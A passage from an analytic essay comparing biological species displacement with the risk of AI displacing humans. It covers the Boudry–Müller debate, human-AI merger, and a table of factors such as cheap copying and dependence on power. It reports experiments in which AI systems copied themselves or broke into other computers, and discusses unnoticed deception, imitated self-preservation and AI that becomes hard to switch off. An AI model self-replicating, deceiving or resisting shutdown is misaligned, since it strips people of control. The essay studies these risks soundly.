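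Müller and colleagues also argue that nobody controls the copying of models that anyone can download and modify. Boudry answers that many breeders with different aims are still breeders, and that such breeders are the reason dogs became so varied. This answer seems right for models that people choose to copy, but it doesn't cover a model that copies itself.

Boudry's other two replies are weaker. He says chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program chooses only chess moves, so it has no opportunity to escape. He also expects any feral AI systems to end up in a lasting arms race with people, as computer viruses have, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. That is largely because a parasite needs its host. Human hunters did not need mammoths, and Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several large mammals to extinction.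 He answers that people, unlike mammoths, would have obedient AI systems to defend them. This would help only if those systems were capable enough and stayed obedient.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complicated AI system only by its behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. They don't consider this evolution, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

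In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human writing and their future spread doesn't depend on whether they deceive anyone. *Instrumental succession* also attributes apparent self-preservation in AI systems to imitation. But Boudry had written in May that companies retrain models that deceive people. If so, a model's future depends on whether people notice its deception, and deception that nobody notices may persist. Imitated self-preservation could also cause harm, even though natural selection never acted on the model.

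Boudry and his critics both support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. They disagree mainly about how close such agents are to evolving without human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system can evolve. People still decide which major models to train and sell, so AI development is much closer to breeding than to evolution in an ecosystem.

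### Merging with AI

Humans and AI might also evolve together. In 2025, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, meaning that natural selection would act on the pair as a unit. Something similar happened long ago, when one microbe began living inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria that supply most of the energy in human cells.

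According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023), the main requirement for such a transition is that children inherit the interactions with AI that affected their parents' survival and reproduction, for example by receiving copies of their parents' AI systems. Systems that helped families raise more children would then become more common, along with those families' genes.

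Microbes that pass only from parent to child depend on their hosts reproducing, while those that spread between strangers can harm their hosts and still spread. Current AI systems don't pass from parent to child. Millions of unrelated people use the same few models, and companies replace those models many times in one human generation. A model also spreads through sales, whether or not its users have children.

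A merger might not leave people in charge either. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes of their own and cannot live outside a cell. If humans became the dependent partner, they could survive in large numbers and still lose control of their future.

### Comparing the causes

Seven biological causes help explain why some species displaced others or died out. The table gives each one's likely effect on the chance that AI would displace humans.

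| Cause | Does it apply to AI? | Displacement of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cost of intelligence | Hardly, because copying is cheap | More likely |
| Slow generations | No, but humans breed slowly | More likely |
| Small populations | Many copies but few designs, and humans are numerous | Less likely |
| Overlap in resources | Partly, through electricity, land and paid work | Less likely by competition alone |
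| Interbreeding | No | Little effect |
| Inherited culture | Yes, and copying preserves it exactly | More likely |
| Limits from birth and metabolism | No birth limit, but AI needs power and chips | Less likely while people supply them |

The finding that intelligent animals tend to be rare and slow to recover doesn't carry over to AI. Large brains slow reproduction in mammals, but an AI model needs most of the equivalent resources only once, during training. Hintze estimates that training Qwen3-0.6B took on the order of 10²³ calculations, but the finished weights fit in a file of about 1.2 gigabytes that anyone can copy within minutes. More capable models often need more chips to run, so each copy still requires some additional resources.

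Copying also removes the slow reproduction that made gorillas so vulnerable to hunting and Ebola. Gorillas take decades to recover from a bad epidemic, but if people deleted 99% of a model's copies, the rest would need to double only seven times to replace them. In a conflict with AI, humans would be the ones who reproduce slowly, since the world's population grew by only about 2% a year even at its fastest, in the 1960s.

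Fast copying doesn't guarantee fast evolution, because a new large model takes weeks or months to train. Hendrycks imagines several generations passing within minutes, which is plausible for small changes, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions, but not yet for whole models.

Small numbers were probably a large part of why the Neanderthals died out, but eight billion people are in no danger from a run of bad luck or a shortage of partners. A million copies of an AI model are more vulnerable than their number suggests, because they all share the same weaknesses. Ireland's potatoes had the same problem in the 1840s, when most of the crop was a few nearly identical varieties and a single disease destroyed much of it. But companies can train another model if one fails, whereas there is no second human population to replace ours. A similar imbalance could have been enough to replace the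 Neanderthals, if modern humans kept arriving from elsewhere and no more Neanderthals did.

People need food and AI systems need electricity, so their niches overlap much less than those of two mouse species in the same field. If the overlap (ρ) were 0.1, one side could exclude the other only if it were ten times better at competing. But people and AI systems both use land, water and power, and both can do paid work, which is how most people get their food. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that a system good at replicating itself would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

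Low overlap in resource needs also protects a species only from competition, and humans displaced gorillas mainly in other ways. AI systems, or the people using them, could likewise damage the conditions human life depends on, even if AI systems don't compete with humans for food.

Humans and AI systems cannot interbreed, so AI could not absorb people as modern humans absorbed some Neanderthals. This hardly changes the chance of displacement, but it would make displacement more complete, because people would leave behind only what AI systems had learned from human writing.

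Human writing gives AI systems a large share of the knowledge that made humans powerful. AI systems can also pass on skills more reliably than humans can. In Henrich's equation, α is the amount by which a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much copies vary. Copying a file of weights makes an identical copy, so α is zero and even a single copy preserves the skill. β is also zero, so copying alone doesn't improve the skill. But a company can improve one copy through further training and distribute the result to all the others at once, while a human expert has to teach each student separately.

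Sharing skills between models with different designs is harder, because one model's weights usually don't work in another. A new model can learn from an old one's output, but in Hintze's work the offspring model acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Even so, AI systems can preserve and spread knowledge faster than people can.

The width of the mother's pelvis and the energy the body can supply limit the size of human brains. AI isn't limited in the same way, because the owner of a data centre can add more chips. But AI uses far more power than a brain. The chip that Hintze rented can draw up to 700 watts, about 35 times as much. People also build the chips, maintain the power lines and pay for the electricity, so an AI system that eliminated people today would soon stop working.

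AI systems depend on people to build and run the power stations and chip factories they need. This is the clearest difference between AI and the species that have displaced others, and it makes AI systems currently resemble livestock, whose numbers depend on people. This dependence protects people from displacement, but the protection would weaken if machines could do this work without human help. It could weaken earlier if hospitals and power grids come to rely on AI, because people would then find it much harder to switch the systems off.
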